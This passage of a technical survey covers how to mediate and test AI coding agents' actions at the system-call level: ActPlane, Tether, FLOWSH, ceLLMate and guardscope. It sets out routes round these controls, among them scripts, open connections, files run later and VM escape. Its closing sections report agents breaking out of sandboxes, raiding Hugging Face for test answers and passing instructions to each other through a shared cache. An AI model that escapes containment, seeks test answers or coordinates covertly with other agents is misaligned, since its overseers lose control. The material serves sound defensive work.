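| One event | 29% | Never push to the main branch |
| Several events | 16% | Run the full test suite before committing |
| Judgement about reasoning or style | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |

A code checker handles the first group better, so ActPlane covers only the 45% in the second and third. Rules about several events are a minority, but 81% of the projects had at least one. They also depend most on context, with 95% requiring knowledge of the project or the current task, compared with 73.6% of all checkable rules. For example, the kernel can't enforce "run the full test suite" until someone specifies the command that runs it.

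ActPlane uses a language model for that translation. A Codex agent wrote rules for all 607 instructions in the two groups, at about three cents each, and only two needed a second attempt to compile. A rule that compiles may still not match what the project's owners meant.

A harness can keep a similar history of tool calls. Sapien, by Tiffany and colleagues, lets a policy list the permitted sequences of calls, including calls that may interleave. *LEANGUARD* (2026) lets a policy test whether something happened earlier and whether a state has held ever since, and proves that its checker evaluates these conditions correctly for every history. But a history of tool calls doesn't include a commit made by a script, so ActPlane keeps its record in the kernel.

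### One rule, from its text to the kernel check

An ActPlane rule has a source, a target operation, an effect, an optional condition on earlier events and a reason for the agent to read. Zheng and colleagues give this rule for a project written in Go:

| Part | Text | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Source | `source AGENT = exec "claude"` | Label the agent's process `AGENT` |
| Effect and target | `kill exec "git" "commit"` | Stop any process that starts a commit |
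| Who it applies to | `if AGENT` | Only processes with that label |
| Condition | `unless after exec "go" "test" exits 0` | Allow the commit if the tests have passed |
| Expiry | `since write "**/*.go"` | A later change to the source code cancels the pass |
| Reason | `because "Run go test…"` | Explain what to do instead |

Suppose the agent edits `main.go` and then runs a script that commits the change. ActPlane handles this as follows:

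1. Before the agent starts, a compiler turns the rule into a compact table entry for an eBPF program. Each label becomes one bit in a 64-bit number.
2. When the agent writes `main.go`, the program matches the file name and marks any earlier test pass as out of date.
3. The script runs in a new process, which inherits the `AGENT` bit.
4. When the script starts `git commit`, the program finds a matching operation, the `AGENT` bit and no valid test pass. It kills the process.
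5. The kernel reports the rule's number. Software outside the kernel looks up the reason, and the harness passes it to the model.
6. The agent runs `go test`. When that process exits with status 0, the program records a pass, and the next commit goes through.

The check applies the rule exactly as written, so it accepts any successful `go test`, even one that covers a single package. An agent could also commit with a different Git program, which the rule wouldn't match.

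### Refusing, killing and advising

The rule's effect can be `block`, which refuses the operation before it happens, `kill`, which ends the process afterwards, or `notify`, which only sends the agent a message. Two-thirds of the effects in the translated rules were `notify`, so most of these effects guide an agent that is trying to comply but wouldn't stop a hostile one.

Killing the program is acceptable for `git commit`, because it has barely started when the signal arrives and has probably not changed the repository. Killing comes too late to stop a deletion or a message to a server, so those rules should use `block`, which works only if the kernel has eBPF security hooks enabled. ActPlane's code includes a function that checks for these hooks, and an operator should run it before relying on any `block` rule.

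### Labels that follow data

To keep `.env` off the network, ActPlane gives the file a label and spreads it with the data. If L(x) is the set of labels on x, the main steps are:

- process p reads file f: L(p) ← L(p) ∪ L(f)
- process p writes file f: L(f) ← L(f) ∪ L(p)
- process p starts process q: L(q) ← L(q) ∪ L(p)

Researchers call this information-flow control. If a test reads `.env` and saves a key in `/tmp/a/settings.json`, the new file gets the label, and so does any process that later reads it. A `block` rule then denies that process's connections. A rule that matched only the name `.env` would not cover the copied key.

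Labels record where data may have gone, so a process that reads `.env` and then fetches an unrelated page loses its connection even if it sends none of the file's contents. Labels also never disappear by themselves, so they build up on caches, logs and other files that many programs share.

ActPlane can miss data sent over a connection that was already open. In *ContractWarden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested ActPlane against 19 properties that they had designed their own system to meet, and it fully met nine. One of its main gaps was that it didn't check data when it was sent, so a program could connect, read a protected file and then send the contents. ContractWarden checks both connecting and sending, and it refused such transmissions in all 30 runs. The comparison favours ContractWarden, since its developers chose the properties and ran ActPlane only once on each, but the gap matters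 for any rule like the one about `.env`.

### Domains that can only add limits

An agent may need further rules as it works, for instance to confine a sub-agent to one folder. ActPlane groups processes into domains, each covering a process tree, and combines their rules so that

policy(child) = policy(parent) + rules added by the child.

A child domain can't remove or weaken an inherited rule. It also can't get around one, for example by creating a label that would satisfy the exception in a parent's rule. A checker in the kernel enforces this whenever an agent submits a new rule.

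Only rules that a trusted process loads before the agent starts can therefore protect against a hostile agent. Rules the agent writes for itself only help it avoid mistakes, since an attacker could influence them.

Zheng and colleagues let a rule's author clear the labels it created, within the author's own domain and those below it. They also suggest starting a fresh subprocess to drop accumulated labels. This conflicts with the principle that a child inherits its parent's labels, and untrusted code could escape the `.env` rule if it were able to start such a subprocess. A builder should let only a trusted launcher start a process without inherited labels.

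### What the 190 test cases measured

Zheng and colleagues took 38 of the translated instructions and had an agent write five short work sessions for each. Two followed the instruction and three broke it, either directly, through a script, or through something that looked harmless, such as a build command. They replayed each session, let the tested agent continue for up to five steps, and used a language model to judge the outcome. A violation counted as correctly handled only if the system intervened and the agent then worked towards complying.

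| System | Correct outcomes | Violations handled (of 114) | Compliant sessions disturbed (of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model judging each tool call | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns on tool calls | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| Information-flow labels on tool calls | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

The systems that checked tool calls did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations, but they handled almost none of the hidden ones, where the forbidden step happened inside another program.

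The gap between the two versions of ActPlane, by contrast, arose because an agent that received an error with no explanation usually didn't correct its course. The kernel detected about three-quarters of violations in both versions, so the 53.7% understates how well the version without explanations protects the computer. The full version missed 26 of the 114 violations, which is the more relevant figure for a mediator that has to resist attack.

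Most errors came from rules that were too narrow or too broad. When the researchers gave the translating model the evidence from the 28 mishandled violations and let it revise the rules once, ActPlane handled 26 of them correctly. This shows that the rules can be repaired, but it doesn't measure how well the repaired rules would work on new cases.

Zheng and colleagues also ran 361 workplace tasks that the agent could complete only by doing something unsafe. Without enforcement, the agent did the unsafe thing in 106 tasks, and ActPlane prevented 78 of these (74%). ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks in which the agent had acted safely without enforcement.

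### The cost of keeping history

With 32 rules, ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's tool calls by 1.9% and a build of the Linux kernel by 6.5%. With 100 rules, the overhead was at most 8.4%. No rule fired in these tests, so the results don't include the overhead of handling a violation.

Programs that do little except open and read files slow down much more. With 100 rules, opening a file took 13.4 microseconds instead of 0.58. In Cui and colleagues' comparison, ActPlane's overhead on such programs was 33–61% in a virtual machine and 137–179% on a faster physical one. ContractWarden, which has a simpler policy, had overheads of 12–13% and 36–62% respectively. The kernel build is a better guide to ordinary coding work, but a tool that searches a large repository could have overhead closer to these higher figures.

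### When A reads `.env` and B connects

ActPlane attaches labels and domains to processes, which causes trouble when two actions share one. Suppose A is a function in the harness that loads the project's settings, and B fetches documentation in another thread. The following consequences come from ActPlane's design, not from a reported experiment:

1. A reads `.env`, and the whole harness process receives the label.
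2. B tries to connect to `docs.example.org`. The rule finds the label on the process and refuses, although B never touched the file.
3. The label stays, so the harness can't open new connections for later actions either. It may even lose access to its own model, unless the rule makes an exception for the model's server.

If the rule used `kill`, it would end the harness and A along with B. If B had connected before A read the file, the rule wouldn't fire, and hostile code in B could send the key over the open connection. So the same two actions can cause a needless refusal or a leak, depending on which runs first.

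The label isn't exactly wrong, because B could have read the key from A's memory. Giving each thread its own label would therefore be safe only if threads couldn't access each other's memory.

If the harness instead starts A and B as separate sibling processes, only A's process gets the label. No published test covers this for ActPlane with overlapping tool calls. The closest evidence is from ContractWarden, which also shares labels among the threads of a process. In 30 runs, a process that had read a restricted file lost network access while its sibling kept it. In another 30, a restricted child process exited without passing its restriction to its parent.

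Even so, A's label can return to the harness through A's output. ContractWarden spreads labels through pipes, so a harness under its control would pick up A's label when reading that output. Every process the harness started afterwards would inherit the label. The harness therefore has to run outside the labelled domain and keep track of its own labels.

### Tether's label for the model's context

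The harness can't drop A's label when it receives the output, because the model may repeat a key from that output in a later command. Tether therefore gives the agent's context, meaning everything the model has received, its own label.

Tether runs each command in a temporary sandbox, traces its system calls and translates them into 11 kinds of operation, such as reading, copying and uploading. A local proxy holds each outgoing request until the policy has approved everything so far, and file changes reach the real disk only if the whole command passes. Let T be the label of the context, σ(f) the label of file f, and ⊔ the operation that combines two labels into one at least as strict as either. Leaving out labels for folders, the main rules are:

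- the agent reads f: T ← T ⊔ σ(f)
- the agent writes f: σ(f) ← σ(f) ⊔ T
- a command copies f to g: σ(g) ← σ(f), and T doesn't change

In the example with the server list, the copy makes the report sensitive without restricting the agent, so the agent can still upload other files.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They proved seven properties of the policy for command sequences of any length. One is that secret data never enters the model's context. The proofs assume that Tether translates system calls correctly. Random testing and attacks by another model exposed several translation errors, such as mishandled hard links, and the researchers fixed them.

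In replays of recorded sessions from two collections of programming and administration tasks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly interrupted 74 of 1,590 harmless sessions (4.7%). Auto Mode, the language-model checker in Claude Code, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and interrupted 9.7% of the harmless sessions.

The researchers got the perfect score after refining the policy on benchmark sessions, and they counted only attacks whose every step Tether could trace. They left out attacks involving background processes or databases, which Tether can block but not trace, and harmful code changes in files the agent was allowed to edit. Seventeen of the false alarms came from commands such as `grep -r`, which open every file in a folder and so lead Tether to assume that the agent has read any secrets among them.

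Tether isolates each command, but separate processes alone don't fully separate A from B, because Tether keeps one context label for the whole agent. If A prints something after reading `.env`, the context label rises, and Tether would apply it to B's next request unless the policy approves B's destination.

### A label for each command

B doesn't need A's label if the model requested both actions in the same response, because the model hadn't received A's output when it requested B. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) formalizes this with a "happens-before" relation, under which a tool's result can influence a later call only if the agent received the result before making the call.

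Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, describe a shell for agents that fits this idea well. Each command starts with the label that the model's context has at that moment. It then adds the labels of the files it opens and the servers it contacts:

label(command) = label(context) ⊔ labels(files) ⊔ labels(servers)

The shell returns the final label to the harness with the output. If A and B start together and A opens `.env`, A's label rises and B's stays the same. This again follows from the design, not from a test with overlapping commands.

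FLOWSH also avoids some needless refusals by tracking whether data is trustworthy as well as whether it is private. In the evaluation, it intervened only when a command influenced by untrusted material, such as a web page, tried to send private data to a destination that wasn't allowed to read it. This targets planted instructions, but it would let through a leak that the model caused by its own mistake.

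FLOWSH blocked every attack in 40 attack runs on office tasks with nobody to approve exceptions. The agent finished 58.8% of the harmless tasks, compared with 94.1% in a sandbox that allowed everything. With an approver who never makes a mistake, it finished 88.2% and asked for 1.2 approvals per completed task.

Each command took 0.4–1 second, compared with less than 0.1 second in the permissive sandbox, and whole tasks took 17–34% longer. FLOWSH also ends all of a command's processes when the command finishes, so an action can't leave a test server running for the next action.

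Labels for each command are still coarse. If a package manager reads a private setting and then downloads a public library, FLOWSH treats the download as if it might contain the setting. Splitting such a command into two actions gives more accurate labels than any rule applied afterwards could.

### Following files without refusing anything

Cui and colleagues designed Agent-Warden for tracing, and it can't block a system call. In its controlled test, it recovered the whole chain from an agent's script to an unrelated program, even though the script had renamed the file that linked them. It did so in all 30 runs with each of its two storage methods, on both Intel-type and ARM processors. It doesn't follow data through pipes, io_uring or memory-mapped files.

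Agent-Warden's newer storage method also keeps its marks on files only in kernel memory, so they are lost at a restart or when the kernel frees that memory. FLOWSH stores labels on disk with the files, which suits a rule about `.env` better because a copied key is still sensitive after a restart.

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts a new label for each independent prompt and records a link to the old one, to limit the build-up of labels. It slowed three tasks by at most 8%, but the researchers haven't measured how often its labels spread too far or not far enough. Each label identifies an exchange with the model, so A and B would share a label if they came from the same response.

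### Testing while another action edits

Overlapping actions cause a different problem for rules about order, such as requiring tests to pass before a commit. A test pass is a fact about the project, and the action that commits may not be the one that ran the tests. The mediator therefore has to share the record of test passes between actions, even though labels for private data should belong to one action.

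Overlap can make that record misleading. In ActPlane's published rule language, the test condition opens when the test process exits successfully, and a later edit closes it. Suppose action A runs `go test` while action C edits the code:

1. A starts the tests, which compile `main.go`.
2. C changes `main.go`.
3. A's tests finish successfully, and ActPlane records a pass.
4. The agent commits. No edit has occurred since the pass, so the rule allows it.

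The commit contains code that no test has run. This too is an inference from the rule language. A mediator can prevent such a commit by recording when the tests started and discarding a passing result if the source has changed since then. Alternatively, the harness can test a fixed copy of the project and allow only that version to be committed.

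## Testing a mediator and finding what it misses

Few published evaluations of agent mediators run several of one agent's actions at the same time. Testing one action at a time can't reveal that an action used a permission cached for another, or that a reused thread kept an earlier action's label. Anyone deciding whether to accept a mediator should therefore test each action alone, then repeat the tests while another action runs.

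### Four actions and six probes

The tester begins by listing the actions and what each is allowed to do. The table below is a made-up example. Actions A, B and C run tests, fetch documentation and edit the project, as before. Action D runs a script that publishes documentation to `pages.example.org`. Each probe is a small operation that the tester attempts from inside an action.

| Probe | A: test | B: fetch | C: edit | D: publish |
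|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read `/repo/config.py` | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| Write `/repo/main.py` | Refuse | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| Write to `/tmp/a` | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Connect to `docs.example.org` | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Connect to `pages.example.org` | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |
| Read the user's SSH key | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

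The SSH key should be a decoy and the tester should control both servers, so that a failed test harms nobody.

Probing each action alone takes 4 × 6 = 24 runs, of which seven should succeed and 17 should fail. The tester then repeats every probe once alongside each of the other three actions, which takes 4 × 3 × 6 = 72 runs. Each pair of actions appears twice because either action can make the probe. Each probe should give the same result as before, since running another action at the same time shouldn't change what an action is allowed to do.

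In 15 of the 72 runs, the probing action lacks a permission that its neighbour has. For example, B tries to read `/repo/config.py` while A is running. A mediator that merges the permissions of all running actions would pass all 24 solo runs but wrongly allow these 15 probes. A mediator that grants only the permissions both actions share would also pass the solo runs but wrongly refuse 15 other probes. If k of n actions have a permission, k(n − k) of the overlapping runs test whether an action without that permission can use another action's.

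### Making the actions overlap

If the neighbour has the permission that the probe needs, it should use that permission before the tester sends the probe, so that any shared cache entry or open file already exists. The tester should send the probe while the neighbour is still running, and again just after it finishes to find permissions that remain after their action ends. If tools run on reused threads, the tester should run both actions on the same thread.

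An agent can also attempt the same operation through a shell command, a script that the command starts, a function inside the harness or a process left running in the background. Testing all four routes would increase the 96 runs to 384, which a script can still handle easily.

Faults that depend on timing may appear only occasionally. Repeating the 72 overlapping runs 100 times takes two hours at one second per run. If a probe never fails in n independent runs, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A probe that passes 100 runs could therefore still fail up to 3% of the time, and ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

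Even that assumes random timing, but an attacker can choose when to change the argument. To test for argument races, the tester should make the supervisor pause between reading an argument and answering, and have another thread change the argument during the pause.

### What to record

A mediator has wrongly permitted an action if a forbidden effect took place, whatever its log contains. Joos and Pradel checked for such effects directly, by looking for a changed file or a request that had reached their own attack server. Partial effects count too. AgentSentinel kills a process after a harmful event, and in their tests 37 attacks did part of their damage before the process died. In some of these, the attacker's server received a truncated request.

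To measure wrong refusals, the tester should follow Joos and Pradel in counting the harmless tool calls in which the mediator refused something, and how many of those calls failed as a result. The second count should include timeouts but exclude errors the agent caused itself, such as a mistyped command. The tester should also run each action's real work from start to finish, since six probes won't show whether a whole build still succeeds.

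A mediator can attribute a call to the wrong action and still make the right decision. If A and C are both allowed to read `/repo/config.py` and the mediator attributes C's read to A, it still allows the read, and the mistake goes unnoticed until their permissions differ. The tester therefore needs an independent record of which action made each call. One way to get it is to give every run its own target, such as a file with the action and run number in its name, and compare that name with the action in the mediator's log.

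The tester should record the median delay and the delay of the slowest 1% of calls, both alone and with a neighbour. If a supervisor decides on one call at a time, a three-second model decision about B also delays A's tests.

The tester should set the acceptance limits before the first run. Any wrong permission is a reason to reject the mediator until its builder fixes the fault. A few wrong refusals may be tolerable if every action still completes its work. Attributing a call to the wrong action is a fault even if the decision happened to be right. Probes that should be permitted matter as much as those that should be refused, because a mediator that refuses everything would pass every probe of the second kind.

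### Measuring which actions a control checks

If a forbidden probe succeeds, the mediator may have wrongly allowed it, which calls for a better rule, or never received it, which calls for a different point of interception. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) describes a tool that measures the second kind of fault.

The paper lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, including functions inside the harness, subprocesses, direct network connections, tool servers, scheduled jobs and background processes. It also defines eight designs for placing a control. One has no control, and the others range from a gateway in front of the tool servers to checks in the harness or the kernel.

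guardscope first analyses a control's source code to predict which paths it can check. It then tests a real deployment:

1. It attempts an action that the policy must refuse. The test goes ahead only if the control refuses the action and logs the refusal.
2. It replays 15 fixed actions through an agent harness. No language model takes part, so every run is the same.
3. A separate eBPF sensor, Tracee, records what happened in the kernel.
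4. guardscope compares the control's log with the kernel's record and classifies each action as checked, bypassed or prevented by something outside the policy, such as a network block.

The log alone is not enough evidence of a refusal, so guardscope confirms a reported refusal only if the kernel shows no trace of the action. The check in step 1 matters because a container may start before its control works, and every action would then wrongly appear to bypass the control. ActPlane, for instance, failed to load on two of the kernels that Toyoda and colleagues tried.

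Seven of the 15 actions were calls to tool servers. The other eight wrote files, started processes, made direct network connections or read credentials.

| Control | Tool-server calls checked (of 7) | Other actions checked (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Harness permissions plus a gateway | 7 | 0 |
| ActPlane, in the kernel | 0 | 7 |

ActPlane checked seven actions, allowing six and killing the seventh, a new process. It missed one direct action, a UDP message, because of a known gap in its hooks. Using both controls together would probably have covered 14 of the 15 actions, though the study didn't test that combination. Adding a gateway to a harness check made more details available to the policy but covered no more actions.

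AgentSentinel had a similar gap in Joos and Pradel's tests. It didn't monitor the killing of unrelated processes, so 16 of 20 attacks of that kind succeeded, and improving how it evaluated the operations it did monitor could not have stopped them.

The 15 actions exercised only four of the 15 paths, so the findings for the other 11 are predictions. Toyoda and colleagues stress that a checked action may still receive the wrong decision. Their sensor doesn't identify the tool call behind an event, and the test has no overlapping pairs. A tester needs both guardscope's comparison and the matrix of actions and probes.

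### Encrypted traffic

A call that reaches the supervisor may still carry too little information. When B fetches a page over an encrypted connection, the supervisor receives an IP address and a port, so installing a package and sending out a stolen key can both appear as a connection to port 443. AgentSentinel had no access to the web address or the contents of requests, and it classified the connection to the attacker as safe in 32 of 100 network attacks. AgentBouncer, which has this information, made the same error in two.

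AgentBouncer refuses every outgoing connection except those to its own proxy, which decrypts each web request and passes the full address and contents to a judge for a decision. Like Sandlock's optional proxy, it works only if programs accept its certificates. Programs that accept only certificates they already know will fail unless the builder makes an exception. For other traffic, the judge receives only the host and port.

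AgentBouncer also allows connections within the machine, on the grounds that they can't send data out. That is true only if no unsupervised local service forwards the data. Toyoda and colleagues treat such a service as a separate path for this reason. A developer's machine may already have one running, so the tester should check for one.

A shared proxy brings back the attribution problem, because requests from A and B arrive at the same place. The harness can give each action its own proxy port and have the supervisor stop the action from connecting to any other proxy port.

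Proxies can also protect credentials. Willison describes how Deno Sandbox, a hosted service for running untrusted code, gives the code a placeholder instead of a real API key. The proxy inserts the real key only into requests to an approved host. Malicious code therefore can't read the key and send it elsewhere, but it can still misuse the key at the approved host.

Approving a whole host can leave a way to send data out. Willison notes that Anthropic had overlooked such a route through the file service on `api.anthropic.com`, its own server for programs that use Claude. A rule that checks URL paths can block `/v1/files` and still let the agent use its model. But no proxy can read data that the program itself encrypted before sending. If an action has read a secret, using a label to block its network access is safer than inspecting each request.

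### Tools on other machines

If an agent asks a remote service to delete a customer's record, the deletion causes no system call on the agent's machine, so the local mediator can at most observe the request.

A proxy can check that the request goes to the right address, but it may lack the information to check who owns record 4172. The Coalition for Secure AI describes a gym agent whose permissions specified which endpoint it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. It recommends tying each action to a principal (the person or program on whose behalf the agent acts), an operation, a resource and any conditions. If one agent delegates work to another, the second should never receive wider authority than the first.

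The remote service has to enforce these limits because it stores who owns each record. The harness can request a short-lived credential for each action that covers only one operation on one resource. If the service can't issue such credentials, a gateway in front of it can apply similar rules. Wang and Zheng are exploring this division of work, in which Sandlock would check the method, host and path locally and a gateway would apply rules about what the request means.

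A test should include two accounts on the remote service. The agent, working for one account, tries to change a record that belongs to the other, and the tester then checks on the server whether the record changed.

### Files that other software runs later

A harmless-looking write can cause damage after the action has ended. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Pillar Security showed how an agent could, without leaving its sandbox, write a file that a trusted program outside later ran. The program had the user's full permissions, so the agent's sandbox didn't restrict it.

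Many files in a software project can have this effect. Git can run scripts called hooks when a developer commits, editors may load settings that start programs, and build tools run commands from the project's configuration. Joos and Pradel give the example of code that runs after the agent has finished, in a continuous integration service that automatically builds and tests each new version. When the agent writes such a file, the write may look like any other change to the project.

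Inspecting the contents of each write would help, but AgentBouncer's difficulties with `~/.bashrc` show that this is hard while a program is still running. These files can be protected in the same way as shared scripts, with read-only access and a review of held changes. The later program should also run in its own sandbox, since a reviewer may miss something.

The tester can check this by having each action plant in these files a harmless program that creates a marker file when it runs. The tester then opens the project, commits a change and starts a build as usual, without the mediator. If the marker appears outside the sandbox, the delayed route works.

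### Clicks in a browser

Some agents use websites through an ordinary browser, clicking and typing as a person would. The browser is usually running before the action starts, and it may reuse an open connection for many requests. Deleting a message could therefore produce almost the same system calls as reading it.

Rules about clicks don't help much either. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *ceLLMate* that a click at a given position can mean different things depending on the website, the page's state and the screen resolution. In a preliminary experiment, they stopped an agent from opening Hacker News directly, but it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

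ceLLMate therefore checks the web requests that clicks produce. On GitLab, for instance, a POST request to `/-/user_settings/ssh_keys` adds an SSH key to the user's account, whichever button the agent pressed. Website developers publish a list, called an agent sitemap, that explains what each request does. When the user gives the agent a task, a language model selects suitable rules from a set that trusted people wrote in advance. A browser extension then enforces them.

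The models chose and filled in the right rules with over 94% overall accuracy. ceLLMate blocked the attacks in WASP, a benchmark of planted instructions for browser agents, and added 7.25–15% to response times.

But the method depends on websites or trusted third parties maintaining the sitemaps. It also assumes that the agent can't open local files, change browser settings or use developer tools. A system-call mediator can enforce part of that assumption by blocking the browser's access to the user's files, so the two methods complement each other. ceLLMate doesn't track whether text from a hostile page influenced a later request, so it would allow a harmful request that fell within its rules. Christodorescu and colleagues list predicting such rules automatically from a user's task as an open research problem.

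### Flaws in the kernel or the supervisor

Every mechanism described so far relies on software that may contain bugs. If an action exploits a flaw in the kernel, it can turn off Landlock, change the eBPF tables or read another action's memory. A flaw in the supervisor may be just as serious, because the supervisor has wider permissions than the action and handles paths, addresses and messages that hostile code has written. A proxy that decrypts traffic is another such program.

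The test matrix can't rule out such flaws, because it checks the rules, not the millions of lines of code beneath them. A builder can reduce the risk by installing kernel updates promptly, blocking system calls that no action needs and keeping the supervisor small. Fuzzing, which means automatically feeding the supervisor malformed paths and messages, may find some of its bugs before an attacker does.

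A virtual machine adds another barrier by giving the agent its own kernel. An action that takes control of that kernel still has to break through the software that runs the virtual machine to reach the user's computer. Wang and Zheng put the startup time of Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, at about 100 milliseconds. For an agent running 30 commands a minute, starting a new machine for each command would add about three seconds per minute. Using one machine for the whole session avoids most of that delay, but the actions then share its kernel and still need a mediator to separate them. The supervisor should preferably run outside that machine, as in Abdollahi and colleagues' prototype.

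Virtual machines have flaws too. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security company Trail of Bits, which tested whether GPT 5.6-Cyber, a computer security model, could escape from a virtual machine. The model succeeded often enough for the company to conclude that an "off-the-shelf VM is not enough" for an agent with such skills. Even a virtual display gave the model more code to attack, so a builder who adds a virtual machine should remove its display, shared folders and any other devices that the agent's work doesn't require.

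### The dispute over sandboxing capable agents

The debate over whether these measures are enough intensified after several AI agents escaped their test environments in 2026. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, by the cryptographer Green (2026), describes the best-known case. Agents in OpenAI's training and evaluation systems could reach the outside only through a proxy for software packages. By late May, they had found previously unknown flaws in the proxy and gained access to the internet. They later broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, reasoning that it might hold the answers to their test.

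Some security specialists see this as a failure of one company's sandboxes. Willison quotes Thomas Ptacek, who believes a freely available model from 2025 could have escaped in a similar way with the right harness. Some of Green's details support this view. An OpenAI team noticed an agent posting to a message board the agents had set up, but did nothing. After the agents' traffic crashed the proxy in July, OpenAI rebuilt it without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

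Anthropic's incidents also involved ordinary mistakes. The company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had attacked real systems. A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left internet access open, so Claude didn't have to break out. People who take this view think the remedy is to build and run sandboxes properly. The security researcher Johann Rehberger, whom Willison also quotes, recommends running unattended coding agents in a container, virtual machine or operating-system sandbox, with limited network access, monitoring and no access to the user's credentials.

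The opposing argument is that capable agents will keep finding flaws their operators have missed, as they did in the package proxy and in Trail of Bits' virtual machine. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the AI safety community has mostly treated the incidents as a crisis for alignment, the effort to make models pursue the aims their developers intend. If that effort fails, a sandbox has to withstand an agent that is trying to escape. Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between this community and the cybersecurity specialists.

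Green also describes a problem that stronger sandboxes alone would not solve. In a passage that Willison quotes, he says agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions in a shared package cache, and the instructions changed what the recipients did. He compares this to a computer worm, since one agent can pass the harmful text to the next. The recipient doesn't have to leave its sandbox, because it only reads from a service it needs for its work.

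The same thing could happen between two actions even if the mediator judged every system call correctly. If C may write to a cache and D may read from it, both calls follow the rules. The harness can prevent this by giving each action its own cache, or by letting only a trusted process add packages to a shared one. The tester can check for this by having one action leave a marker in every shared place it can write to and having the others look for it.

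Poor maintenance explains much of what happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, so better sandboxes would probably have prevented some of the damage. But the incidents don't show that a well-maintained sandbox would hold against a model that is good at finding new flaws, and Trail of Bits' result suggests that a standard sandbox would not. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. System-call mediation mainly limits the damage. If an agent has strong hacking skills, the builder should also assume that the mediator may fail and keep valuable credentials and private data off the machine.
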